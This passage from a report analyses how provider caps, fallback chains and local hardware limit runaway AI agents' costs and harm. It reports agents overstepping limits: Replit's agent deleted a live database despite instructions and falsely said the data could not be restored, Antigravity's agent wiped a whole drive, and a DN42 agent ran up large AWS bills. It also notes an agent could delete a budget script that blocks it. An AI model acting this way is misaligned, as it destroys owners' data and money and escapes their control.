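| Too many requests or tokens | 429, often with a waiting time | 429, often with a waiting time | Yes |
| Use growing too fast | 429, "ramp_limit_exceeded" | "Slow Down" | Yes, at a lower rate |
| Provider's monthly cap | 429, "enforced_spend_limit_reached", with no waiting time | 429, "organization_usage_limit_exceeded" | No |
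| Customer's own spending limit | Usually 400, "invalid_request_error" | 429, "organization_spend_limit_exceeded" or "project_spend_limit_exceeded" | No |
| Payment problem or no credit | 402, "billing_error", for payment problems | 429, "credit_balance_exhausted" | No |

Anthropic returns HTTP status 429 and the general error type "rate_limit_error" for both a rate limit and the monthly cap. The two errors differ only in their more specific code and in the cap error's lack of a waiting time. A program that checks only the status will treat a stop of several weeks as a brief rate limit, and Anthropic notes that its own library's automatic retries will keep failing until access resumes.

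OpenAI's Python library raises the same "RateLimitError" for every 429 response. The sample program in OpenAI's guide prints that the request "exceeded rate limit", even if the account has run out of money. An owner who finds that message in the morning may wait for the limit to reset, not realizing that a loop spent the month's budget overnight.

When a customer reaches a limit they set themselves, Anthropic returns error 400. This has the same type as the error for a badly formed request, so a developer might look for a bug in the prompt. But programs usually do not retry a request that the provider has rejected as invalid, and OpenClaw normally reports such errors and stops. A customer-set limit may therefore stop an agent more cleanly than Anthropic's own cap does, though this is not certain, because OpenClaw also sorts some errors by the wording of their messages.

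These rules have exceptions. When Claude Code exceeds the spending limit on its own workspace, Anthropic can return a 429 with a waiting time, much like an ordinary rate limit. OpenClaw groups messages such as "weekly limit reached" with rate limits, though waiting a few minutes will not clear a weekly limit.

Confusing the two kinds of error wastes time but does little other harm if the agent can only retry the same account, but it matters more if the program can send the work elsewhere.

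### Fallback settings

A fallback is an alternative that an agent program uses when its first choice fails. Owners set up fallbacks so that their programs stay available during a provider's outage. A customer-service assistant, for example, can switch to a model from another provider.

Once the retries run out, OpenClaw falls back to another account or key with the same provider, if the owner has added one. If that fails, it tries the next model on the owner's list, which may belong to a different provider. Rate limits, overloaded servers and billing failures, such as an empty credit balance, can all trigger the switch. After a billing failure, OpenClaw stops using that account for ten minutes and tries the next option.

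A long wait can also trigger the switch. Some providers' libraries would otherwise wait as long as the provider requested, which would pause a runaway agent for a while. By default, OpenClaw cuts off these waits at 60 seconds so that the fallback can begin.

This changes how much the owner can lose. If an agent can use several accounts in turn, with limits of C₁, C₂ and so on, then the most it can spend, ignoring delays in enforcement, is:

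C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

A limit on the first account does not cap an agent's total spending if the agent can switch to another provider. The next table shows an agent that spends 50 cents a minute at each of its two providers and then moves to a model on the owner's machine.

| Where the work runs | Limit | Time until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First provider | $50, set by the owner | 1 hour 40 minutes |
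| Second provider | $250, the provider's cap | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Owner's machine | None | Never |

Each provider enforces its limit correctly, but the agent still spends $300 over ten hours, six times what the owner intended, and then keeps running without a bill.

OpenClaw's *Local models* includes an example of this kind of chain. The agent normally uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. If that fails, it switches to a local model, and then to Claude Opus 4.6. The example reasonably sets the local model's price to zero for input and output, but a budget based on those prices would record no new spending while the local model ran, however many calls the agent made. If the local model also failed, the work would return to a paid model.

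The switch can also change the quality of the work. OpenClaw warns that a local model may answer a short prompt correctly and still fail at a full agent task, and that local models lack hosted providers' safety filters. A smaller model that takes over a long, half-finished job could plausibly start a loop that the first model would have avoided. OpenClaw returns to the preferred model at the start of the next turn, but a runaway agent may never finish the current turn.

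Time limits can stretch in the same way, because each model in OpenClaw's chain gets the full time allowance. With three models, a one-hour timeout can become three hours. A separate outer deadline, such as a scheduled job's, still applies.

OpenClaw does not switch models after every stop. The whole fallback chain ends if the user cancels or if OpenClaw's own breaker for runaway costs trips. If OpenAI's misalignment monitoring stops a conversation, OpenClaw holds any queued messages and does not retry. It could treat a spending limit the same way, since a limit set by the owner is also an instruction to stop. Owners can get much the same result by giving unattended agents an empty fallback list and only one account.

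The usage credits described earlier are a built-in fallback that lets subscribers stay with the same provider but pay in a different way. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, customers can set the monthly spending limit on these credits to "unlimited". The work then stops only if the balance runs out, which automatic top-ups can prevent.

OpenAI offers similar credits, and its *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* warns that the balance can go negative when several tasks run at once. A customer can cap automatic purchases each month, but the cap does not cover credits bought by hand.

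An agent may also continue after reaching a limit even if its owner planned no fallback. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a customer on OpenAI's forum describes a coding agent that reached its subscription limit in July 2026 and continued through other paid access, which cost about $453 in one day. The organisation's bill for the month was $812.47, despite a configured limit of $600.

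The customer concluded that the $600 limit had worked as an alert and not as a hard stop, but could not see how OpenAI had implemented it. The dates support that conclusion, since the charges fell on 19 July and OpenAI's hard limits returned on 22 July, according to Baker's history of spending caps, cited earlier. Even a hard limit enforced without delay would have reduced the month's bill by only about $212, because it would still have allowed the first $600.

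The customer now tells agents to record their progress and stop when they reach a usage limit. That is sensible, but it relies on the agent following the instruction. Another participant suggested that OpenAI ask for approval before an agent moves from a subscription to metered use, and that each approval cover a fixed amount. This seems better than a yes-or-no question, which people soon click through without reading.

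### Two deletions that no limit would have stopped

Usage limits depend on an agent's consumption being a reasonable guide to the harm it causes, which it was not in two well-known accidents from 2025.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

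In his first three and a half days, Lemkin had already spent about $600 beyond his monthly plan on work he wanted done. A low enough spending cap might have stopped the agent before it reached the database, but only by coincidence, and Lemkin would probably have raised the cap to keep building.

Later that year, a photographer was using Google's Antigravity to build a tool for sorting pictures. He had switched on a mode that let the agent run commands without approval. He asked it to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. The agent instead ran a delete command on his whole D: drive, bypassing the recycle bin. According to The Register, he had copies of most of the files on another drive.

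At current Opus 5.5 prices, a destructive step like these costs two or three cents if the call reads 100,000 tokens of history from the cache and writes a short command. That is about 1/20,000 of Anthropic's $500 monthly cap, and the call uses one of the thousands of requests allowed each minute. A spending or rate limit strict enough to stop it would also block ordinary work.

Content checks are not much more help. Coding agents routinely delete files, and the command that clears a cache can differ from the one that wipes a drive by only a few characters in the file path. A provider's classifier could flag the second command, but the provider may not know what is on the drive. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring looks for destructive activity, but it may stop the conversation only after the files have been deleted.

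### Harm that accumulates and harm from one action

The next table sorts common accidents by whether more calls make them worse.

| Accident | Harm after one action | Effect of repeating it | What stopping the agent early achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill | A few cents | The bill grows, often faster than the number of calls | A smaller bill |
| Spam | One unwanted message | More people get messages, or the same people get more | Fewer messages |
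| Load on another service | Usually none | The service slows down and may fail | May prevent the failure entirely |
| Repeated writes | One wrong record | More records to find and correct | Less to clean up |
| Deletion of a database | All the data, unless there is a backup | Little or nothing | Nothing, once the command has run |
| Wrong payment | The full amount | Another loss if the agent pays again | Prevents only the repeats |
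| Leak of confidential data | The data is out | Little, if the first message contained everything | Nothing for data already sent |

In the first four cases, an early stop can prevent much of the harm. If an accident would have taken n equally harmful calls and a limit stops it after N, the limit prevents 1 − N/n of the harm. The Mandiant agent made about 15,000 calls. At the average price per call, a $500 limit with a ten-minute delay would have let through about 2,640 of them and prevented about 82 per cent. It would probably also have shortened the disruption to live transactions, which was serious for the company but did not appear on the model bill.

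A limit prevents none of the harm from a single destructive action, because any limit that lets the agent do useful work has to allow at least one call.

Each call does not always do the same amount of harm. The first few hundred spam messages may embarrass a company more than the next few thousand, in which case stopping the agent late is of little use. A server, by contrast, may handle traffic well until it passes a certain point, and a rate limit below that point could prevent the whole accident.

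Whether an accident reaches a limit depends on how much a single tool call can do, not on the type of harm. An agent that deletes 5,000 files one at a time, at 12 calls a minute, needs almost seven hours, so a limit could save many of the files, but one command can delete them all. Similarly, an agent can send 10,000 emails through 10,000 tool calls or write one script that sends them all. The owner has some control over how much each call can do. For example, a payment tool that accepts one invoice at a time, up to a fixed amount, turns a possible single large loss into a series of smaller ones that a limit can interrupt.

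Even when harm accumulates, a spending cap that controls the bill well may limit the harm only very loosely, because the provider measures only model use. Suppose each unwanted email costs three cents in model calls. An agent would send more than 16,000 of them before reaching a $500 monthly cap. If it sent one every hour, it would spend about $22 a month and never come near the cap.

Provider limits can therefore reduce accidents whose harm builds up over many model calls, and they work best when the main harm is the bill. They do almost nothing about a single destructive action. Protecting against one requires a way to block the action, such as restricted permissions or human approval, or a way to undo it. Replit responded to the database deletion by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on an unfinished app could not reach the live data.

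## What does a runaway cost on the owner's own hardware, and what still limits it?

In the two examples below, an agent that loops for a whole day on its owner's machine uses less than $3 of electricity. No company counts its model calls, but the machine's speed limits how much text it can generate. The mail, search and cloud services the agent uses also still have their own limits.

### A day's electricity

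The marginal cost of a local loop is almost entirely electricity:

cost = kilowatts × hours × price per kilowatt-hour

A machine that draws half a kilowatt for 24 hours uses 12 kilowatt-hours, which cost $2.40 at 20 cents each. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) assumes that price when comparing hardware, and the examples here use it too. An owner who pays 40 cents would pay twice as much in each example.

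One of the two machines is a PC with an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The other is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer with 128 GB. For running the OpenClaw agent locally, NVIDIA recommends the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on graphics cards with at least 24 GB, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the DGX Spark.

Hessling measured an average of 55.3 tokens a second on a single RTX 5090 with a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B. A second round of tests, in Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, averaged 52.1. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 14 milliseconds between tokens on the DGX Spark with the recommended model, or about 71 tokens a second.

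The power figures are rougher. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists 435 to 495 watts for an RTX 5090 running a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. On the DGX Spark, Bhimani and colleagues measured as little as 0.17 joules per token with Gemma-4-26B-A4B at 381 tokens a second, which works out to about 65 watts for the graphics chip. Neither figure covers the whole computer, so the table uses 495 watts for the RTX 5090 and adds an assumed 100 watts to each machine.

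| | PC with an RTX 5090 | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Speed, one request at a time | 55 tokens a second | 71 tokens a second |
| Most it can write in a day | 4.8 million tokens | 6.2 million tokens |
| Power used in the calculation | 595 watts | 165 watts |
| Electricity per day | 14.3 kWh | 4.0 kWh |
| Cost per day | $2.86 | $0.79 |
| Cost per 30 days | $86 | $24 |

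These costs are probably a little high for one looping agent, because both power readings come from machines serving many requests at once. On the DGX Spark, the graphics chip drew 1.2 to 1.8 times as much power with 64 requests as with one. If the owner would have left the computer on anyway, the agent adds only the cost of the power drawn above the idle level.

Cheaper cards use less power. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) ran 18 small models on an RTX 4060 Ti in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*. The most efficient model used 0.27 joules per token at more than 325 tokens a second, which implies about 90 watts for the card, or 43 cents of electricity a day.

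A runaway agent on the owner's hardware costs about the same per day whatever it does. Yang and Armour found that switching on a model's reasoning mode multiplied the energy used for a set of test questions by about 3.7 on average, largely because the model wrote more. But an agent that loops until somebody stops it draws roughly the same power with reasoning on or off, and completes fewer steps with it on.

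### The same tokens at API prices

Suppose a looping agent makes one call every ten seconds. On each call it writes 500 tokens and reads a history of 50,000, of which 1,000 are new. In a day it makes 8,640 calls, writes 4.32 million tokens and reads 432 million. Either machine could roughly keep up, since writing 500 tokens takes about nine seconds on the RTX 5090 and seven on the DGX Spark.

The next table shows what that day would cost on two paid APIs. The Claude Opus 5.5 figure uses the cached prices given earlier. Mistral Small, a much smaller open-weight model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, according to Remote OpenClaw, a company blog. Its figure assumes no discount on repeated text.

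| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written, 4.32 million | $86.40 | $1.30 |
| New input, 8.64 million | $43.20 | $0.86 |
| Repeated history, 423 million | $84.67 | $42.34 |
| Total for the day | $214.27 | $44.50 |

The Opus bill is about 75 times the electricity cost of the RTX 5090 machine and about 270 times that of the DGX Spark. These ratios compare the price of tokens and don't account for how much more work Opus 5.5 can do with each token than a model that fits on a desktop.

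Compared with the cheap API, running locally saves money almost entirely on the repeated history. Mistral Small's output alone would cost $1.30, less than the $2.86 of electricity for the RTX 5090. But the API also charges for the history at every step, while a local server can keep its earlier computation in memory and reuse it, so repeating the history adds only a little time.

### What the hardware costs

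The electricity figures exclude the price of the machine, which is far larger. Yang and Armour compared several ways to match the speed of one RTX PRO 6000, a professional graphics card. At second-hand prices, the hardware cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000, and electricity for continuous use cost $500 to $1,700 a year. The electricity would take at least 14 years to cost as much as the hardware.

Spread over five years, that purchase price comes to between $13 and $19 a day. This matters when deciding whether to buy the machine, but a loop does not add to it, because the owner has already paid. On a shared machine with a queue of work, however, a loop that runs overnight delays everyone else's jobs, and that delay could easily cost a company more than the electricity.

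### How fast a local loop can run

At 50 tokens a second, a model can generate at most 4.32 million tokens a day in one stream (50 × 86,400 seconds). A real agent generates fewer because it also spends time reading new input and waiting for its tools.

The speed of a single stream depends mainly on how quickly the machine can read the model from memory, because it has to reread the model's parameters for every token. The DGX Spark reads up to 273 GB a second. One version of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 16 GB, so each token takes at least 59 milliseconds. Bhimani and colleagues measured 72 milliseconds.

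Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is faster than the smaller Qwen3.6-27B because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all of its parameters. On the DGX Spark, Qwen3.6-27B took 84 milliseconds per token even in compressed form, so a loop could generate only about a million tokens a day.

When several requests arrive together, the machine can produce a token for each in one pass through the parameters. Total output then rises much faster than power use.

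| Setup | Tokens a second | Most it can write in a day |
|---|---|---|
| One stream at 50 tokens a second | 50 | 4.3 million |
| DGX Spark, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one stream | 71 | 6.2 million |
| The same, at its fastest with many requests | 244 | 21 million |
| DGX Spark, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, many requests | 381 | 33 million |
| RTX 5090, 64 requests at once | 1,683 | 145 million |

The RTX 5090 figure comes from *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*. The same card produced 889 tokens a second with 16 requests, so four times as many requests gave less than twice the output.

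The gain also depends on the software that runs the model. *SiliconBench* (2026) tested a very small model on a DGX Spark with prompts typical of agents. Going from one request at a time to 16 multiplied total output by 4.3 with the vLLM server, but only by 1.4 with llama.cpp. Hessling used llama.cpp for the 55.3-token test and set it to handle one request at a time, so a second agent on that machine would have had to wait for the first.

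If an agent starts 20 sub-agents on a paid API, they can spend money about 20 times as fast as one would. Sub-agents on a local machine share a fixed capacity, so they slow each other down instead. With 64 requests at once, the delay between tokens for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72 to 521 milliseconds.

The hardware therefore acts as a fairly strict rate limit. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 400,000 output tokens a minute for Opus 5.5. At 244 tokens a second, the DGX Spark generates fewer than 15,000 a minute. The agent in the Mandiant case made 15,000 calls in under an hour. If each call generated 500 tokens, the DGX Spark would need about eight and a half hours to make the same number, which would give the owner more time to notice.

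### Memory and long histories

A local model also has a context window, which is often smaller than a hosted model's because of the owner's settings and the machine's memory. NVIDIA recommends at least 32,000 tokens for OpenClaw, and 64,000 or more if memory allows. Hessling's 55.3-token test used a window of 65,536 tokens, which brought the card's memory use to 22.1 GB out of 32.6 GB.

The run described earlier, which starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, would exceed a 65,536-token context window at its 57th request. An agent that can't compact its history might then get an error and stop, but one that can would carry on from a summary.

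Memory also limits how many agents can be active at once. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B loaded, the DGX Spark had room for the histories of 301 requests of 8,704 tokens each, which is equivalent to about 40 agents with 65,536 tokens each. The same calculation for Gemma-4-31B gives only three agents, although the way it stores long histories may allow a few more. If an agent started the 781 sub-agents in the earlier example, most would wait in a queue.

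Long histories also slow the agent down. Yang and Armour had four models write very long answers. By the end of the answers, speed had fallen to between 19 and 46 per cent of its level over the first 8,000 tokens, while power stayed at 78 to 94 per cent. Part of the slowdown happened because fewer long requests fit in memory together, so a single agent would probably slow down less.

As an agent's history grows, each step costs more on a paid API. On the owner's machine, each step takes longer instead, so the agent completes fewer steps per hour at about the same hourly cost.

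### Heat, crashes and an owner who notices

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the RTX 5090 machine warms a room about as much as a small electric heater. Graphics cards slow down when they get too hot, and shut down if slowing doesn't cool them enough. A blocked fan or a hot day might therefore end a runaway agent's loop, but a well-cooled machine can keep running for a very long time.

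Bhimani and colleagues left two desktop computers built to the DGX Spark design running tests unattended for 251 hours, and none of the 272,630 requests they analysed failed. They restarted the model server between tests, so no single process ran the whole time. Still, the result suggests that an owner cannot count on overheating or a crash to stop an agent overnight. A 251-hour loop on one machine would cost about $8 in electricity.

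Software can also fail before a run begins. Bhimani and colleagues tried three times to run one version of a model with half its layers on each of two machines. All three attempts failed before measurement began, so they left that version out of their analysis. A crash halfway through a run would end the loop unless another program restarted the agent.

The owner may also notice a looping agent on a PC they use every day, because the fans get loud and other programs slow down. NVIDIA's *Run OpenClaw with a Local LLM* strongly recommends a dedicated or isolated machine to protect the owner's files. This is good security advice, but these signs are much easier to miss on a separate computer kept out of sight.

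NVIDIA also describes OpenClaw as an agent that "runs continuously", so a busy machine does not necessarily mean something is wrong. The guide tells owners to review the agent's logs regularly, and they would find a loop that way if they checked often enough. The electricity bill is a poor way to detect one, since a month of looping adds only $24 to $86 and the bill may arrive weeks later.

### Limits at the services an agent uses

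An agent running on a local model still faces limits from any outside services it uses. Mail companies limit how many messages an account can send, search services charge for queries or block automated ones, and code-hosting sites limit requests. These companies built their controls mainly to prevent spam and abuse and to manage shared capacity, so protection against accidents is a side effect here too.

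For some accidents, these limits work better than a cap on model use because they count the harmful action directly. In the earlier spam example, a $500 cap on model spending let through more than 16,000 emails. If the agent's mail service allowed 500 messages a day, the agent could send no more than that, wherever the model ran. NVIDIA's advice to give an agent dedicated accounts also helps, because the mail service can then suspend the agent's account without suspending the owner's.

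No outside service meters what an agent does entirely within the owner's machine, such as deleting files or filling a disk. Cloud services meter an agent's actions, but they may let the agent do a lot before anyone sees the bill.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account from inside DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. Its owner had given it a key to an AWS account and a deadline of the following week, when the key would expire. The administrators told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request.

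The agent also prepared to scan the network to see which addresses respond. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), its plan called for five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, along with other AWS services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of all these servers and services. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

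The owner noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. InfoQ does not name the model behind the agent, so the agent could have used a paid API or a local model. The AWS charges would have been the same either way, and they were about 2,300 times the cost of electricity for a day's looping on the RTX 5090 machine.

A spending cap at a model provider would have helped little, because a few cheap model calls can start an expensive server. AWS's activity log records a server launch within minutes, but InfoQ reports that the cost can take up to 24 hours to reach the billing data behind AWS's budgets. The key's expiry date was a firmer limit, though another six days at the same rate would have cost about $39,000.

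The DN42 community, which the owner did not control, eventually banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people could join. Lan Tian also describes attempts to waste the agent's AWS traffic and to catch it in a "tarpit", a trap that keeps automated visitors busy. These attempts may have added to the bill, and they show that strangers who notice a runaway agent do not always try to limit the damage.

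### Between a paid API and an owned machine

Many owners use something between a proprietary API and their own hardware. The table shows what the day of 8,640 calls described earlier would cost under each arrangement, roughly in order of how much control the provider keeps. The rental price of $1 an hour is an assumption.

| Where the model runs | What the owner pays for | Extra cost of the day's loop | Who else can stop the model |
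|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model through an API | Each call, by the token | $214 for Opus 5.5 | The provider |
| Open-weight model through a paid API | Each call, by the token | $44.50 for Mistral Small | The hosting company |
| Flat subscription | Each month | Nothing, until the allowance runs out | The provider |
| Shared university cluster | Graphics-processor time from an allocation | Up to 24 hours for each processor | The university |
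| Rented graphics processor | Each hour | Up to $24 | The rental company, by switching off the machine |
| Owned machine | Electricity | $0.79 to $2.86 | Nobody |

An open-weight model behind a paid API still has a provider and a charge per call, but the same spending cap takes longer to stop a loop when tokens are cheaper. A $500 cap would stop this loop after about 2.3 days with Opus 5.5 and after more than 11 days with Mistral Small.

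A flat subscription has no price per call, but the provider's session and weekly limits can still stop the loop.

Some universities let researchers run open-weight models on shared computers. The Kempner Institute's *HPC Agentic Recipes*, a guide for a Harvard cluster, explains how to connect Claude Code to a model running on the cluster's graphics processors. Researchers use their allocated processor time instead of paying a cloud company for usage. Such clusters usually limit how long each job can run so that people can share the machines, and that limit would also end an agent's loop.

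An owner who rents a graphics processor pays only by the hour, whether the agent is looping, doing useful work or sitting idle, so the bill contains no sign of a runaway. The loop adds nothing to the bill if the owner is renting the machine all month anyway, but if the owner planned to switch it off when the task finished, every extra hour costs another dollar.

The agent's access to the rental account matters more than the hourly price. An agent that can use one rented machine for a day can waste at most $24 in this example. If it also has a key that can rent more machines, there may be no limit, as the owner of the DN42 agent discovered.

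## What protection is lost when no provider is involved?

Moving an agent from a provider's API to the owner's machine removes the provider's power to cut the agent off, along with other protections. A provider helps limit runaway agents in at least five ways, and the table shows what remains of each when the model runs locally.

| What a provider supplies | Example | What is left on the owner's machine |
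|---|---|---|
| A stop that needs no action by the owner | A monthly cap blocks the agent at 3 a.m. | Nothing, unless the owner has set a limit or the machine fails |
| A bill the owner may notice | An unexpected card charge | A slightly higher electricity bill, and fan noise |
| Enforcement outside the agent's reach | The provider counts requests on its own servers | Limits that the agent may be able to change |
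| An observer of many accounts | The provider sees the same fault in hundreds of customers' agents | Nobody; owners have to compare notes |
| A default that careless users also get | Every new account has a cap and rate limits | Whatever limits the agent program includes |

Local inference removes the automatic stop, the observer and the provider's defaults, and it reduces the bill to an amount few people would notice. It also removes enforcement outside the agent's reach, but the owner can restore that, for example by putting a limit on a separate machine.

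Even on a paid API, a loop can run for days before anyone notices the charges. In *An Expensive Little Snafu*, artlu describes asking an agent program to process one large text file. The request never succeeded and artlu found another approach, but the program kept retrying in the background. Each day it used up that day's credits in about half an hour, then switched to a pay-as-you-go provider for the rest of the day. By the time artlu noticed, about a week later, the retries had cost a couple of hundred dollars. On the two local machines described earlier, a week of looping would cost between $6 and $20 in electricity, and artlu might never have noticed.

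Error messages can also alert an owner. Shifu's OpenClaw agent, described in *The Autonomous Agent Trap*, woke every 55 minutes to check a server's health. This should have taken about 26 short calls a day, but the agent investigated so thoroughly that it made more than 300. Shifu found out only because Google began refusing requests that exceeded its rate limit. A local model has no such quota, so the checks could have continued for months.

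Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* points out that OpenClaw can freely read and write files and run commands on its host. If a budget script on the same machine blocks the agent, the agent might edit or delete the script while trying to clear the error. It could not do that to a counter on a provider's servers unless the owner had given it an administrator's key.

A provider that monitors many accounts is most useful when one fault affects many owners. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the host of a proprietary model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while a fix to an open-weight model works only where people choose to install it. If an open-weight model tends to repeat itself, copies without the fix will keep doing so on their owners' machines.

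Losing providers' default limits matters more as local models become easier to install. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes agent, has a one-click option for this in its desktop app, according to its *Run Hermes Locally with Ollama*. Provider controls can also push people toward local models. After Anthropic limited how subscribers could use Claude in outside agent programs, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) showed those who had been "cut off" how to switch to open models, and recommended running them locally for "zero API costs, and full control".

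### How much longer a run lasts

A simple model gives a sense of how much the automatic stop matters. Suppose several independent causes could end a run, and each has a constant hourly rate, meaning that its chance of ending the run in the next hour does not depend on how long the run has lasted. The expected length in hours is then:

1 / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

If the owner would notice after 12 hours on average (a rate of 1/12 per hour) and a provider's cap would act after 2 hours on average (1/2 per hour), the combined rate is 7/12 per hour, and a hosted run lasts about 1.7 hours on average. Without the cap, it lasts 12 hours, seven times as long. The chance that a run lasts more than eight hours, roughly a night's sleep, rises from under 1 per cent to 51 per cent.

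A local machine may also be slower. At a fifth of the hosted speed, 12 hours of looping does as much work as 2.4 hours on the provider's servers. The local run would then last seven times as long as the hosted run but do only about 1.4 times the work.

All of these numbers are assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumptions | Hosted run | Local run | Local work compared with hosted, at the same speed | At a fifth of the speed |
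|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner notices after 12 hours, cap acts after 2 | 1.7 hours | 12 hours | 7 times | 1.4 times |
| The same, but without a bill the owner takes 24 hours | 1.7 hours | 24 hours | 14 times | 2.8 times |
| Owner notices after 1 hour, cap acts after 2 | 40 minutes | 1 hour | 1.5 times | 0.3 times |
| Owner notices after 12 hours, cap acts after 30 days | 11.8 hours | 12 hours | About the same | 0.2 times |

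If the owner is equally quick to notice a runaway agent with or without a provider, a local run lasts 1 + (A ÷ B) times as long on average, where A is the owner's average time to notice and B is the cap's average time to trigger. Losing the cap therefore matters most when the owner is slow and the cap would have been fast. It makes almost no difference for a cheap loop that would have taken weeks to reach the cap.

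The right speed to assume depends on whether the runaway is one agent or many. A single agent may run about as fast on a good desktop as through an API, so the same-speed column fits it better. If an agent starts hundreds of others, they all have to share one machine. The DGX Spark's output in the earlier comparison was about 1/27 of what Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows. At that speed, 12 hours of local looping would do about a quarter of the work of the 1.7-hour hosted run.

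Constant rates are a simplification, because a cap acts when spending reaches a certain amount and an owner is much less likely to notice anything at 3 a.m. than at noon. The simplification hardly matters for the cap, since the hosted run would average 1.8 hours instead of 1.7 if the cap always acted at exactly two hours. The owner's habits matter more. Somebody who starts an agent on Friday evening and returns on Monday morning might take 60 hours to notice, and a local run would then last about 30 times as long as a hosted run with the two-hour cap.

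### The case that little is lost

The strongest objection to worrying about this lost protection is that the harm people report is usually the bill, which was the main loss in most of the runaways described so far. AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* gives a second-hand account of another runaway, in which a scheduled task ran 46 times in 26 hours while a second session ran in the background. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asks the company to protect customers from "infinite billing loops". Local inference nearly eliminates this harm, so the owner no longer needs most of the protection it removes.

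In the earlier example, an agent looping for a day cost $214 with Claude Opus 5.5, or about $8.93 an hour, and $2.86 in electricity on the PC with an RTX 5090. With the assumed two-hour cap, the average hosted run would cost about $15. The average local run would last seven times as long but cost $1.43.

Suzuki Shoten's own runaway agent led to the same conclusion. The OpenClaw agent was supposed to confirm every half hour that it was working, but early on 29 March 2026 it started looking for tasks. Its instruction file for the check contained only a comment, and another file had an instruction to find tasks proactively. A third had an instruction to check the session's status after every reply, which lengthened the session and led to more work. In 2 hours and 36 minutes the agent spent $1.29, about 43 times the expected daily cost.

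Suzuki Shoten found no built-in feature in OpenClaw for detecting a runaway agent, and recommends a monthly spending cap at the provider. But it also moved the half-hourly check to a small local model, where the cap doesn't apply. The change was still sensible, because each check now starts a fresh session and reads only one short file, and a failure would cost almost nothing.

Slow hardware also limits the damage, and the owner can switch the machine off. This works immediately, with no billing delay and no key to revoke, but somebody has to be there and know that something is wrong.

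### Costs that fall on other people

This argument is convincing when the agent can affect only its owner. But if the agent can send messages, use other people's services or change shared data, a longer run can do more harm even when it costs the owner less.

The previous example can be extended to show when this matters. Suppose the loop also does x dollars of harm an hour to other people, and that both machines work at the same speed. The average total cost is then:

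- Hosted: 1.71 × (8.93 + x)
- Local: 12 × (0.12 + x)

The two runs do equal harm overall when x is about $1.35. Above that, the local run does more, although its owner still pays less. If each unwanted email wastes ten seconds of somebody's time, valued at $20 an hour, about 25 emails an hour would reach that threshold. If the local machine works at a fifth of the hosted speed, the local run is worse only if the loop would do more than about $20 of harm an hour at the hosted speed.

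A growing bill also gives the owner a reason to stop the agent, even if they don't know whom it is bothering. A local loop costs the owner almost nothing, so the people it bothers have to complain or the services it uses have to act. Those services' own limits on messages and requests still apply.

None of the local cases below involves documented harm to anyone except the owner, so the reply relies mainly on reasoning about what agents can do, whereas many real bills support the objection. Moving an agent to local hardware probably reduces the expected harm if it only writes text or edits files in a backed-up folder, but could easily increase it if the agent sends email unattended.

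### Documented local loops

Most public reports of local loops come from people trying to fix a setup, who tend to describe the fault in more detail than how long the run lasted. The best-documented long run did not involve an agent.

*Fixing a stuck Ollama runner and building a GPU watchdog* describes a model that McCanna runs at home on a mini PC with Ollama, a popular program for local inference. McCanna noticed that the fan was running at full speed although nobody seemed to be using the server. The model was supposed to be shutting down, but its process had kept the graphics chip about 89 per cent busy for roughly 20 hours without receiving any requests. Ollama's stop command had no effect, but restarting the service ended the process.

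At 85 watts, those 20 hours used about 34 cents of electricity. McCanna says the problem had happened before and attributes it to a known bug in Ollama. The post notes that "there's no provider watching for outages". The incident shows how long a home machine can run without doing useful work when the main warning is a noisy fan, though it was not a runaway in the sense used here because no agent was making calls.

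Cline, a coding assistant, entered a true agent loop when people used it with certain local models. *Cline + Ollama stuck in a loop in 2026* (Jovan Chan, 2026) explains that the Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote their tool calls in one format while Cline expected another. Cline treated each call as ordinary text, told the model that it had not used a tool, and asked it to try again. The model then sent the same call again.

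The loop continued until the conversation filled the context window, the session timed out or Cline stopped with an error. It created no files, so the user lost only time. The bug was still unfixed in early June 2026, although adding a file of formatting instructions avoided it. Limits in the software ended these runs and would have applied whoever hosted the model.

Other reports involve different faults:

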